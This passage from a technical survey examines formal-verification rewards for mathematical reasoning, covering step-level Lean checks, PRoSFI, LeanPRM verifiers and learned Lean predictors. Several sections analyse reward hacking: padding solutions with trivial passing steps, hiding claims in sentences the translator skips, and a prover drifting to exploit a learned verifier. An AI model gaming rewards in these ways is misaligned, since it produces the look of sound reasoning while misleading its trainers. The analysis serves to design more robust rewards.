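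Lin and colleagues test for bad statements without a judge, by looking for two different provable answers to a problem that has only one. They reward their prover for finding a proof that works with two answers, so it becomes better at exposing statements that are too loose. The test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated, a smaller share than with the open autoformalizers. Running it before training would remove some problems that a policy could exploit, though it can't detect a flaw in a written argument.

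Developers also have to keep the second pipeline out of training decisions. If they repeatedly adjust the reward or choose checkpoints based on its verdicts, they select for solutions that pass both systems, and agreement between the two becomes weaker evidence that the solutions are sound.

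## Can each reasoning step be checked and rewarded?

To check and reward a solution step by step, a pipeline has to split the text into claims, write each claim as a Lean theorem together with the facts it relies on, try to prove each theorem separately, and combine the results into a reward.

### From sentences to theorems

Hu, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *StepProof*, give an example in which the cutting alone takes some care. The problem asks for the average of the two smallest positive integers u for which 14u leaves remainder 46 when divided by 100. The written solution halves everything, so that 7u leaves remainder 23 when divided by 50. It then multiplies by 7, finds that u is 39 or 89, and answers 64. In Lean, where `%` gives the remainder and `↔` means "if and only if", the halving step could look like this:

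```lean
theorem step₁ (u : ℤ) : 14 * u % 100 = 46 ↔ 7 * u % 50 = 23 := by omega
```

Hu and colleagues split the solution at its periods. They couldn't formalize two of the resulting sentences, "Make sure you see why this is the case" and "This is the set of solutions to our original congruence," so they deleted them by hand. They also moved a third sentence, which explains why multiplying by 7 is reversible, ahead of the multiplication that depends on it. Deleting the first sentence is harmless, but the second claims that the solution hasn't lost or added any values of u. Removing it is safe only if the earlier theorems hold in both directions, as `step₁` does.

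*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split each solution into steps, with instructions not to change anything even if the solution is wrong. If the model's output is unreadable, the program splits the solution at periods and line breaks instead, which can cut a decimal number in two.

Each theorem then needs the right hypotheses. To check a rewritten inequality, Liu and colleagues make the old inequality the hypothesis and the new one the conclusion. FaithSieve, by Wang and colleagues, takes the hypotheses from its proof states. *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (2026) prompts the translator to include a named hypothesis for each earlier step that the current one depends on. The prompt also permits extra hypotheses, so a translator could add an assumption that makes a bad step provable.

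Sometimes the hypotheses contain the hardest part of the reasoning. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the step to verify is that it originally cost $36. The Lean theorem assumes that the sale price is 0.4 times the original price, so Lean checks only the division and not the step from "60% off" to 0.4, where a student is most likely to go wrong.

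Counting arguments have the same problem. *HERMES* (2025), which uses Lean to check steps while a model is still reasoning, includes the step that 5 shirts, 6 pairs of pants and 8 hats make 5 × 6 × 8 = 240 outfits. The simplest Lean version, `5 * 6 * 8 = 240`, checks the multiplication but not the reason for multiplying.

### How many steps get through?

StepProof uses Isabelle and treats each sentence of a proof as a claim to prove. It translates one sentence at a time, checks it together with the lines that have already passed, and retries a failed sentence without discarding the earlier ones. A user can also leave a sentence unproved for now and assume it for the rest of the proof.

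Hu and colleagues tested this on the reference solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with the small open model Llama 3 8B as translator. With one attempt, 6.1% of the solutions passed in full, compared with 5.3% when the model translated the whole solution at once. The difference is about ten problems, so it could easily be due to chance. With up to ten attempts per failed step, 27.9% passed. A whole-proof method based on Zhou and colleagues' work reached 25.3% with 64 attempts, though the attempt counts aren't comparable because each of those attempts covers a whole proof rather than one sentence.

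After ten attempts, StepProof still hadn't verified a single step in 50.5% of the solutions. Hu and colleagues think the main obstacle is sentences that don't translate into provable claims, rather than the model's ability to write Isabelle. When they lightly edited 100 number theory solutions by hand, the number that passed in full rose from 6 to 12. They used a small model and loaded only Isabelle's basic library.

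The reference solutions are correct, so these tests measure how many correct proofs pass. They don't show how often StepProof would accept a false step.

Liu and colleagues checked individual steps in model-written solutions, some of which were wrong. Their pipeline gives each step one of four labels: no verification needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. GPT-4o translates the steps into Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 makes up to 16 attempts at each proof. Of 43,652 steps from Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 MATH problems, 30,809 became valid Lean statements (70.6%, though the paper gives 72.2%). The prover proved 25,017 of these statements, or about 57% of all steps.

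These labels are only weakly related to whether the solution was right. Of the steps the prover proved, 56.7% came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps it failed to prove. This is partly because a wrong solution can contain many correct steps. Translation errors also contribute. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, rated 18.6% of the Lean statements as a poor match for the written step.

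### Using the labels to choose answers

Because single labels are unreliable, Liu and colleagues don't reject a solution for one unproved step. They train a very small neural network to predict, from the sequence of labels alone, whether the final answer is right. They then take a weighted product of its score and the score of a process reward model, which rates individual steps. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems when these scores are used to choose among five solutions. The last two columns show the process reward model combined first with a second learned scorer, then with the Lean labels.

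| Solver | One solution | Lean labels only | Process reward model only | Plus learned scorer | Plus Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.1 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 35.6 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 40.8 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 52.4 |

Lean labels help more than a second learned scorer on all four solvers, but on the first three the margin is two to four problems out of 500. The labels alone do surprisingly well given how little they contain. Some of their success may come from the length of the sequence, which the small network can also use, because longer solutions may be wrong more often.

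Liu and colleagues didn't use the labels to train the solver. They suggest this as future work, and the main obstacle they give is that checking a step takes four to eight times as many model calls as scoring it with a process reward model. As a rough comparison, if each of JURY-RL's 1,024 solutions per update had ten steps, about 7,000 of those steps would become Lean theorems. At 2.67 proof attempts per theorem, the average Liu and colleagues found with a limit of eight, checking them would take about 19,000 attempts per update, while JURY-RL makes at most 2,048.

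### From step verdicts to a reward

The simplest reward is 1 if every step passes and 0 otherwise. The reward can also be the share of steps that pass, or the share that come before the first failure. To compare these rewards, consider a correct solution and a flawed one, each with ten steps, and suppose the pipeline accepts each correct step 90% of the time. In the flawed solution, step 5 is false and always fails, but the steps after it follow correctly from it.

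| Reward (average, invented acceptance rate) | Sound solution | Flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if every step passes, otherwise 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Share of steps that pass | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Share of steps before the first failure | 0.59 | 0.31 |

The all-or-nothing reward always gives the flawed solution nothing, but it does the same to about two thirds of sound ones. Rewarding the share of steps that pass barely distinguishes the flawed solution from the sound one, and a policy could erase the difference by adding trivial steps. With ten trivial steps that always pass, the flawed solution would average 0.905, slightly more than the sound one. Stopping at the first failure doesn't prevent this. If the ten trivial steps come first, the flawed solution averages 0.65 under that rule, compared with 0.59 for the sound one.

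There are good arguments for and against rewarding steps after the first error. In the solution that goes from 2x = 16 to x = 8, the second inference is valid, and punishing it discourages reasoning that the policy should keep. But if the original equation is still among the hypotheses, it contradicts 2x = 16, so any later step can be proved and a pass carries no information. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) rewards individual tactics in models that already write Lean. It treats all tactics after the first error as failed because those tactics build on an invalid beginning.

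Marking every step from the first error onward as wrong is harsher for written mathematics, where the apparent error is often a translation failure. One false rejection at step 2 would mark eight correct steps as wrong. Giving later steps a neutral reward seems safer, because their correctness is unknown.

A neutral reward also suits sentences that state no proposition, such as "we argue by induction on n" or "let k be half of n", because penalizing them would teach the policy to stop explaining its plan. But the policy could then move its substantive claims into sentences that the translator tends to skip. Liu and colleagues' prompt reduces this risk by requiring the translator to verify every numerical operation, however simple, although it also lets the translator skip steps it judges simple and intuitive. Nobody appears to have tested how a policy would respond to that exemption.

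### PRoSFI: the policy writes the steps in a fixed format

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* takes a different approach, called PRoSFI, and does use it for training. It trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from ProverQA, a collection of artificial logic puzzles in which each premise appears both in English and as a Lean formula. In one puzzle, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and if Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect. The question is whether it is true that Hattie does not gain community respect.

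The policy first reasons in ordinary language, then writes a structured list of steps. Each step has four parts:

- a label
- the premises or earlier steps it depends on, which must number fewer than five
- one conclusion, written as a formula
- the name of the logical rule it uses.

A program, not a language model, turns each step into a small theorem whose only hypotheses are the listed dependencies. In simplified notation, the two steps for Hattie become:

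```lean
variable {Person : Type} (hattie : Person) (brave stands respected : Person → Prop)

theorem s₁ (h₃ : brave hattie) (h₄ : ∀ x, brave x → stands x) :
    stands hattie := h₄ hattie h₃

theorem s₂ (h₁ : stands hattie → respected hattie) (s₁ : stands hattie) :
    ¬¬respected hattie := fun n => n (h₁ s₁)
```

The last conclusion must be identical to one of the answer options, here the formula saying that "Hattie does not gain community respect" is false. The policy doesn't write any proofs. Simple Lean tactics or other automated provers do that, and the reward depends on the result:

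$$R = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{answer correct and every step verified} \\ 0.3 & \text{answer correct, some step not verified} \\ 0.1 & \text{answer wrong, format correct} \\ 0 & \text{format incorrect} \end{cases}$$

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the effect of this reward changes during training. Suppose that six of eight solutions have the correct answer but none passes every check. The six get an advantage of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73, the same as under a reward for answers alone. Once two of the six also pass every check, those two get +1.68, while the four with correct answers but unverified steps drop to −0.37 and the two wrong ones get −0.95. Training now pushes the policy away from correct answers with unverified steps, which a reward for answers alone could never do.

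The researchers trained on 769 puzzles and compared PRoSFI with two baselines. One used the same model and GRPO but rewarded only the answer and output format. The other had the model write complete Lean proofs after its prose, with the same reward levels as PRoSFI. They tested all three on the hard part of ProverQA and on 128 even harder puzzles they generated, called Extra. Soundness is the share of all outputs that have both a correct answer and valid reasoning, according to the language model GPT-OSS-120B.

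| Training reward | Correct answers, Hard | Sound, Hard | Correct answers, Extra | Sound, Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Model writes Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Rewarding answers alone raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 46.0% to 91.3%, but only about one in four correct answers came with sound reasoning. Correct answers without sound reasoning are easy to produce on puzzles with only two possible answers, since a guess is right half the time. With PRoSFI, accuracy was slightly higher and about four in five correct answers came with sound reasoning. PRoSFI also worked on another kind of logic puzzle, in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than in training, soundness was 80.9% with PRoSFI and 47.9% with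 the answer-only reward.

The baseline that wrote its own Lean rarely earned the full reward (13.77% on the hard puzzles, 4.35% on Extra) because few of its proofs compiled. Those that did were usually a single tactic such as `simp`, with little connection to the prose. If successes are independent, about 70% of groups of eight on Extra contain no verified proof, and in those groups the reward again depends only on the answer. The researchers write that this baseline lowered both accuracy and soundness compared with rewarding answers alone, but their table shows that both fell only on Extra. On the hard puzzles, soundness rose by 11 points.

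### How good is the soundness measurement?

The soundness results depend on a language model's judgments, which the researchers checked by hand on ten outputs each from PRoSFI and the answer-only baseline. The judge was right about all ten baseline outputs but slightly too strict with PRoSFI's, rejecting two for minor flaws that the reward ignores. One cited unnecessary premises, and the other named the wrong rule. This suggests that the table understates PRoSFI's soundness.

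However, only three of the ten PRoSFI outputs were completely correct, and five contained invalid deductions. If 76% of outputs were sound, as the judge found on the hard puzzles, a random sample of ten would almost never have results this poor. The sample was probably not typical, so it is weak evidence about the overall rate. Even so, a few misjudgments could not explain gaps of 54 points on the hard puzzles and 44 on Extra.

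### Conflict-Aware Fusion: a Lean reward without the training

*Conflict-Aware Fusion* proposes a Lean reward for every step, also for logic puzzles. Its main training method doesn't use Lean. A program applies the puzzle's rules mechanically, and the model gets +1 if its final answer agrees with the program's and −1 if not. The proposed extension translates the model's reasoning into Lean tactics and gives step t the reward

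$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{Lean accepts the reasoning up to step } t \\ -1 & \text{a tactic fails or introduces an inconsistency} \\ 0 & \text{the reasoning is incomplete} \end{cases}$$

Each verdict covers everything written so far, so one failure would turn every later reward into −1. Early false rejects would therefore have the same drawback as described above. It is also unclear how an intermediate step could earn +1. A correct but unfinished proof scores 0 as incomplete. The usual way to leave the rest open is to write `sorry`, but the researchers' software scores that as −1.

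The researchers ran two small checks of this idea. In the first, they wrote eight short Lean traces by hand about whether Socrates is mortal when the premises contradict each other. Lean gave all eight the expected reward, taking 0.36 seconds for each. The software returned one verdict per trace, not one per step.

In the second check, a program translated 187 benchmark questions into Lean and generated the proofs mechanically. Lean accepted 104 of the 105 statements labeled true but confirmed only 30 of the 82 labeled false. The puzzles count a statement as false if it doesn't follow from the premises, whereas Lean needs a proof of its negation to confirm that it is false. On puzzles where the researchers deleted an essential rule, Lean confirmed none of the 20 false answers. They propose keeping the rule-following program for these cases.

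In this check, Lean's results match the benchmark's true labels, but a program produced the proofs, so the check doesn't test whether the pipeline can translate and grade a model's written reasoning steps. The match is also uninformative for 12 of the true statements and 30 of the false ones, because they came from puzzles with contradictory premises, where Lean can prove any statement and its negation. The researchers list training with the Lean reward as future work, so the strong results they report for their models come from the rule-following program.

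### What the structure costs

PRoSFI's checks are reliable largely because the policy has so little freedom. It picks from predicates already defined in the prompt, and a fixed program builds the theorems, so there is no autoformalizer that could repair a bad step. In mathematics, a solution often has to introduce its own objects, such as an auxiliary point or a cleverly chosen function, which nobody has defined in Lean beforehand. The policy would have to define them itself, and its definitions could be wrong or make a step too easy to prove.

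The format also has no field for a temporary assumption, so a proof that supposes x is negative and derives a contradiction would have to repeat "if x is negative" in every conclusion until the end. StepProof has a similar weakness, since Hu and colleagues found that it handles sequential proofs better than structured ones. Adding fields to the format could handle contradiction and case splits, but each one makes the format harder for a small model to learn.

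Free prose avoids these limits but leads to the low pass rates and noisy labels in StepProof and Safe. The gap between them and PRoSFI isn't a fair measure of the value of structure, because logic puzzles with formal premises are much easier to check than word problems or MATH problems.

### Valid steps that miss the goal

A solution can prove nothing useful even when every step passes. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a step in a Lean proof can be true in isolation but unusable for the current goal. PRoSFI avoids the problem by requiring the last conclusion to match an answer option. *Turing Agent* (2026), a system that formalizes research mathematics, applies a stronger test to longer proofs. When it splits a goal into smaller claims, Lean must verify that the claims together imply the goal before the system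 starts to prove them.

For 2x + 3 = 17, such a test could look like this:

```lean
theorem combine (x : ℝ) (s₁ : 2 * x + 3 = 17 → 2 * x = 14)
    (s₂ : 2 * x = 14 → x = 7) : 2 * x + 3 = 17 → x = 7 :=
  fun h => s₂ (s₁ h)
```

The proof only chains the two steps together, so it would fail if either were missing. But if the pipeline lets a prover use any tactic, `linarith` can solve the equation directly, and even the solution that only substitutes 7 will pass. A reward pipeline should therefore restrict this test to pure logic, which works when the written steps connect. Many sound solutions leave small gaps between steps, though, and this restriction would reject them unless a translator filled the gaps first.

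Running all these checks on every solution takes a lot of computation, and a fixed format rules out much of ordinary mathematical writing. *LeanPRM* avoids both problems by running Lean in advance and using its verdicts to train a model that reads ordinary proofs.

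## Can Lean train a verifier that reads ordinary proofs?

A process reward model learns from solutions in which every step is labeled correct or incorrect. Human annotators wrote about 800,000 of these labels for PRM800K, a collection of solutions to short-answer problems. A cheaper method has a model continue a solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the known final answer, but this doesn't work for proofs because they have no final answer. *LeanPRM*, released in October 2026, gets its labels from Lean instead, and the trained verifier takes no Lean as input.

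### Writing the prose and the Lean together

The researchers started from about 17,800 theorem statements that already existed in Lean, mostly in two collections called NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. For each one, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a proof as numbered steps, pairing each sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean line that carries it out. A proof that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t looks like this:

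| Written step | Lean step |
|---|---|
| Squares of real numbers are nonnegative, so (t − 1)² ≥ 0 | `have h1 : (t - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)` |
| Expanding gives (t − 1)² = t² − 2t + 1 | `have h2 : (t - 1) ^ 2 = t ^ 2 - 2 * t + 1 := by ring` |
| So t² − 2t + 1 ≥ 0 | `rw [h2] at h1` |
| Rearranging gives 2t ≤ 1 + t² | `linarith [h1]` |

Lean accepts all four lines, so all four sentences get the label "correct". If the model had expanded the square as t² − t + 1, `ring` would have failed. Steps 2, 3 and 4 would then have gotten the label "incorrect", because that label applies to the first failing step and every step after it.

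The model wrote each proof in one pass, without feedback from Lean. With feedback, it would have fixed its mistakes or given up, and those mistakes are needed as examples to train the verifier. The model was always prompted for a real proof, so it made its errors while trying to succeed. Because the same model writes the prose and the Lean together, no separate autoformalizer could silently repair a flawed argument, although the two versions can still differ.

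A second model call then read the proof together with Lean's output and chose one of four outcomes:

- The proof compiled and the prose matches it, so every step is correct.
- The mathematics is wrong, unjustified or incomplete at the first failing step. The model assigns the error to one of ten classes.
- Only the Lean syntax is at fault. The model gets one attempt to patch it without changing the mathematics, and the proof stays only if it then compiles.
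- The theorem statement is faulty, or the prose and the Lean describe different mathematics. The model discards the proof.

The second and third outcomes can be hard to tell apart. In one proof, Claude had to show that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever d divides n. It used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but cited the lemma in a form that the installed version of Mathlib didn't accept. Although the written step was sound, the second model classed it as a misapplied theorem.

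After filtering, the collection has 10,634 proofs, of which 6,370 are correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 labeled steps.

### How many "incorrect" steps are really incorrect?

Claude Opus 5 acted as the judge in two audits of the labels, without seeing them. No person checked the labels. In the first audit, the judge read 100 proofs and named the first incorrect step in each, if there was one. It gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labeled "correct". Of the 47 labeled "incorrect", it found an error in 27 and none in the other 20.

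The second audit looked for the source of this disagreement. The judge saw 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes and decided whether each step was true and adequately justified.

| Class of first error | Steps judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction (formal) | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Misapplied theorem (formal) | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other (formal) | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
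| Misused automation (formal) | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption (mathematical) | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound (mathematical) | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

In the four formal classes, the Lean line often failed for reasons unrelated to the mathematics, and the judge found 77% to 93% of the flagged steps sound. The researchers removed every proof whose first error was in one of these classes, about a third of the incorrect proofs.

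The researchers kept the mathematical classes, but in the two largest the judge still found 43% of the flagged steps sound. If the other mathematical classes are similar, about 1,850 of the 4,264 incorrect proofs have their first "incorrect" label on a sound step, though the samples are small and the number could plausibly be anywhere from 1,300 to 2,400. At the same rates, the filter removed only about half of the wrongly flagged steps. The researchers attribute most of the rest to the second model misclassifying steps that failed in Lean for formal reasons as mathematical errors.

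The judge may have been too generous, since it was a Claude model reading the mistakes of other Claude models. If its judgments were mostly right, a "correct" label is reliable, but an "incorrect" label often means only that the model couldn't write that step in Lean. Wrongly labeling one step "incorrect" also mislabels every sound step after it.

This noise is probably systematic. Long steps, compressed steps and steps that cite a library theorem are harder to write in Lean, so a verifier trained on these labels may learn to score them low even when they are sound. A policy rewarded by that verifier would learn to avoid such steps, much as it would with an autoformalizer that handles some styles of proof better than others.

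The researchers also had to remove clues that would let the verifier guess a label without checking the mathematics. About 75% of the NuminaMath proofs are incorrect, compared with 6% of the Lean-Workbook proofs, so the verifier could usually guess the label from the source alone. To balance the labels, they repeated the rarer kind of proof within each source, so each incorrect Lean-Workbook proof appears about 17 times. They also dropped incorrect proofs in which the text of the failing step points out the error. At least one such proof remained. It needs arbitrarily large numbers with a certain property, but it proposes the number 1 and describes this as "the weak point of this attempted construction".

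### Rewarding the verifier

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO. The verifier reads a theorem and its numbered written steps, reasons about them, labels each step and gives an overall verdict. Its reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\cdot\mathbb{1}[\hat{v} = v]$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the verifier's verdict and v the true one. If the proof contains an error, $R_{\text{step}} = R_c R_i$, where $R_c$ is the fraction of correct steps that the verifier labels correct and $R_i$ is the fraction of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. (If there are no steps of one kind, that fraction counts as 1.) If the proof is correct, $R_{\text{step}}$ is 1 when the verifier labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

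Suppose a proof has six steps and the last two are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 has $R_c = 1$ and $R_i = 1/2$, so $R_{\text{step}} = 0.5$. Its verdict is right, so the reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Labeling every step correct earns 0, and labeling every step incorrect earns 0.3 for the verdict alone.

Flagging one step too early, from step 4 onward, gives $R_c = 3/4$ and a reward of 0.825. In this proof, flagging one step early therefore reduces the reward half as much as flagging one step late. When most of the steps are incorrect, an early flag reduces the reward more than a late one, and on a fully correct proof any flag reduces the reward to 0.

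### Lean labels against human labels

For comparison, the researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on PRM800K with the same method and the same 500 updates. They tested both verifiers on 200 held-out proofs of their own, LeanPRM-Bench, and on four outside benchmarks:

- *Hard2Verify* contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade all 1,860 steps, which took over 500 hours.
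- ProcessBench asks for the first error in mostly short-answer solutions, which people have labeled.
- PRMBench starts from correct solutions into which a language model has inserted errors.
- IMO-GradingBench has about 1,000 human-graded proofs for 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

All scores in the table are percentages. The LeanPRM-Bench score is the percentage of proofs for which the verifier labels every step as the benchmark does. *Hard2Verify* and IMO-GradingBench use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on correct proofs and the accuracy on flawed ones. The last column gives the range for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which received the same instructions but no further training.

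| Benchmark | Untrained 4B | Human labels | Lean labels | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |

Lean labels give the best results on every benchmark except ProcessBench, where training on them barely improves on the untrained model and training on human labels adds nearly nine points. The researchers think the main reason is a difference in conventions, because their labels flag any step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only when it makes the solution invalid. They haven't tested this, but in a longer training run the number of steps their verifier flagged too early on ProcessBench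 rose from 158 to 379. The noisy labels could also have made the verifier too strict.

Learning to solve problems didn't make the model a better verifier. Training the same model with a reward for correct final answers raised its accuracy on held-out problems from 30.0% to 47.5%. As a verifier, it matched the untrained model on LeanPRM-Bench and did worse on all four outside benchmarks.

The 14-point lead on LeanPRM-Bench is the weakest evidence in the table, because the benchmark comes from the same pipeline as the training data. If 43% of its 100 incorrect proofs also have a sound step flagged, a perfect verifier would agree with the benchmark on at most 157 of the 200 proofs, or 78.5%. The best commercial model scored 80.3%, so the commercial models may already be near the limit set by labeling errors.

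For one of the proofs that all four commercial models "mislabel", the benchmark's own label seems wrong. The theorem is that any 1,985 distinct natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. There are nine such primes, so there are 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents, and the product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square. Step 5 argues by induction that n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. As long as more than 512 numbers are left, two of them match, so that pair can be set aside and the argument repeated. The benchmark labels this step incorrect, but the written argument looks complete.

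Step 6 has a real gap. It lists each pair by the square root of its product and assumes that there are as many roots as pairs, but 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both have the root 6. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, while the other two models accepted the whole proof. The Lean version of step 5 already lists pairs by their roots, which would explain why Lean failed at step 5. The verifier from the longer training run also flagged step 5, so it gets full credit for matching Lean's label.

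Some of the improvement over the untrained model on the outside benchmarks may come from formatting, because an answer that the software can't read counts as wrong. In LeanPRM's tests, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 52.4% on *Hard2Verify*, but Pandit and colleagues, using their own prompt, measured 77.6% for what appears to be the same model on the same metric. That is higher than the scores of the 4B and 8B verifiers trained on Lean labels (72.8% and 66.7%). The comparison between Lean labels and human labels is fairer, since both verifiers had the same prompt and training.

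Even so, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. PRM800K contains short-answer solutions and LeanPRM contains proofs, so the verifier trained on Lean labels was also trained on text more like that of *Hard2Verify* and IMO-GradingBench. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language-model judge, which would separate the two effects.

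### Picking the best of several proofs

The researchers also tested whether the verifiers could pick a correct proof from N attempts at each IMO-GradingBench problem. They chose one at random from the proofs the verifier accepted. With N = 16, the verifier trained on Lean labels picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the one trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for a random choice. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct.

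A gain of 3.5 points is small for a verifier with a balanced accuracy of 66.4%. If it were equally accurate on correct and flawed proofs, about 46% of the proofs it accepted across the benchmark would be correct. One likely reason is that balanced accuracy pools all 30 problems, so a verifier can do well partly by accepting proofs of easy problems and rejecting proofs of hard ones. Picking among attempts at one problem removes that advantage. GRPO also compares solutions to a single problem, so the 3.5-point gain is probably the better guide to how well such a verifier would work as a reward.

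### FoVer: labels for formal steps

*LeanPRM* had to match each formal verdict to a sentence of prose. FoVer, the method in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, avoids this by training the verifier on the formal steps. Its 40,000 training steps come in equal parts from the Isabelle solutions to word problems described earlier and from logic puzzles checked by Z3, an automatic solver. Half of the steps are incorrect.

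Suppose a puzzle gives A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", and asks whether C follows. A model might correctly derive B from A and "A implies B", but then derive C from B and "A implies B", citing the wrong premise. Z3 rejects the second step even though C is true. The label applies to the exact text the verifier trains on, so poorly written Lean can't cause a sound sentence to be labeled invalid. The disadvantage is that the verifier has to apply what it learned from formal text to ordinary prose.

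Lean can train a verifier that reads ordinary proofs, to some extent. On ProcessBench, the chance that the verifier scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model. When the verifiers chose among seven solutions, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose by only 1.7 and 1.4 points.

FoVer's gain on ProcessBench is compatible with LeanPRM's poor result there because the two tests use different measures. FoVer's measure depends only on how the verifier ranks steps, so being equally too strict about every step doesn't lower the result. LeanPRM's verifier had to identify the first wrong step, a task that penalizes excessive strictness. FoVer's Llama verifier was also sometimes too strict. When a solution rounded 245/45 = 5.444… to 5.44 while looking for a whole number between 4.2 and 5.44,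 the verifier's score for that step fell from 1.00 to 0.68, although the rounding doesn't change the answer.

### Has anyone used such a verifier as a reward?

No published training run appears to reward written proofs with a verifier trained on formal labels. LeanPRM lists this as future work, and FoVer tests its verifier only for choosing answers and detecting errors. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) and *QED-Nano* (2026) train proof-writing models with learned graders, but neither grader learned from Lean's verdicts. QED-Nano's grader, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 83.9% on the same *Hard2Verify* measure in Pandit and colleagues' tests, so a developer would need a reason, such as cost, to choose a small verifier trained on Lean labels instead.

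The closest experiment tested whether a trained model can replace Lean in checking proofs that other models write in Lean. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 4.84 million Lean programs to predict whether Lean would accept them. In the best practical combination, one model screens each proof and a second predicts Lean's messages for those that pass. This combination was right about 87.8% of 68,932 proofs from other provers.

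They then trained a prover with GRPO and ran Lean and the predictor in parallel on each batch of 1,024 proofs. When the predictor finished, after about 90 seconds, they kept the Lean verdicts that had arrived, about 43% of the total, and used predictions for the rest. Each training step took about 720 seconds instead of 1,050. The prover solved 62.2% of miniF2F problems on the first try, compared with 62.4% after training with Lean alone.

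The predictor became less reliable as the prover adapted to it, accepting 17.8% of invalid proofs at step 25 and 28.9% at step 250. In runs with weaker predictors, one accepted 74.1% of invalid proofs by step 250 and the weakest accepted 99.6%, which Milikic and colleagues describe as consistent with reward hacking. They could measure the drift because Lean can check any Lean proof afterward. A developer who uses a learned verifier on prose has no such check, so a slow rise in false accepts would look like the prover improving.

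### What a learned judge gives up

Unlike Lean's kernel, a learned verifier can accept a proof of a false theorem. A pipeline like the one Chen and colleagues built also checks each new answer as it appears, while LeanPRM's labels describe mistakes that two Claude models made before training began. A policy under training will make other mistakes, including some that the verifier was not trained to catch.

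In exchange, the learned verifier reads the argument itself and returns a verdict on nearly every solution. It can also approve correct proofs that Lean fails to confirm in time. In Milikic and colleagues' experiment, 870 proofs timed out. With a longer limit, Lean settled 797 of them and accepted 463. The learned verifier had approved 80.1% of those 463.

Arunkumar and colleagues used selection error to predict the damage from a faulty reward. For a verifier that answers only yes or no, this error equals one minus the balanced accuracy. It is 0.34 for LeanPRM's 4B verifier on IMO-GradingBench and 0.27 on *Hard2Verify*, while the pipelines that translate whole proofs were close to chance on Gui and colleagues' small numerical errors. The mistakes in the two sets of proofs are very different, and pooling across problems makes the verifier look better than it is, but a learned judge of this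 quality may well beat an autoformalizer that corrects a proof's mistakes as it translates.

Developers could limit the drift by periodically pausing training, labeling some of the policy's own proofs with Lean, and updating the verifier. But LeanPRM's procedure requires a model that writes Lean alongside the prose. A policy that writes only prose would again need an autoformalizer, though only for a small sample, so slower checks and human review would be practical.

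## Does training on formal proofs improve informal mathematics?

Training on Lean's labels made a verifier better at judging written proofs, but judging proofs and solving problems are different skills. Three claims about solving problems are easy to confuse:

- Training a model on Lean proofs makes it better at problems stated and answered in ordinary language.
- Training a model's written solutions with a reward that depends on Lean makes it better at them.
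- Giving a model formal material while it answers, without any further training, makes it better at them.

In all three cases, "better" usually means that more final answers are right.

### Why practice in Lean might or might not carry over

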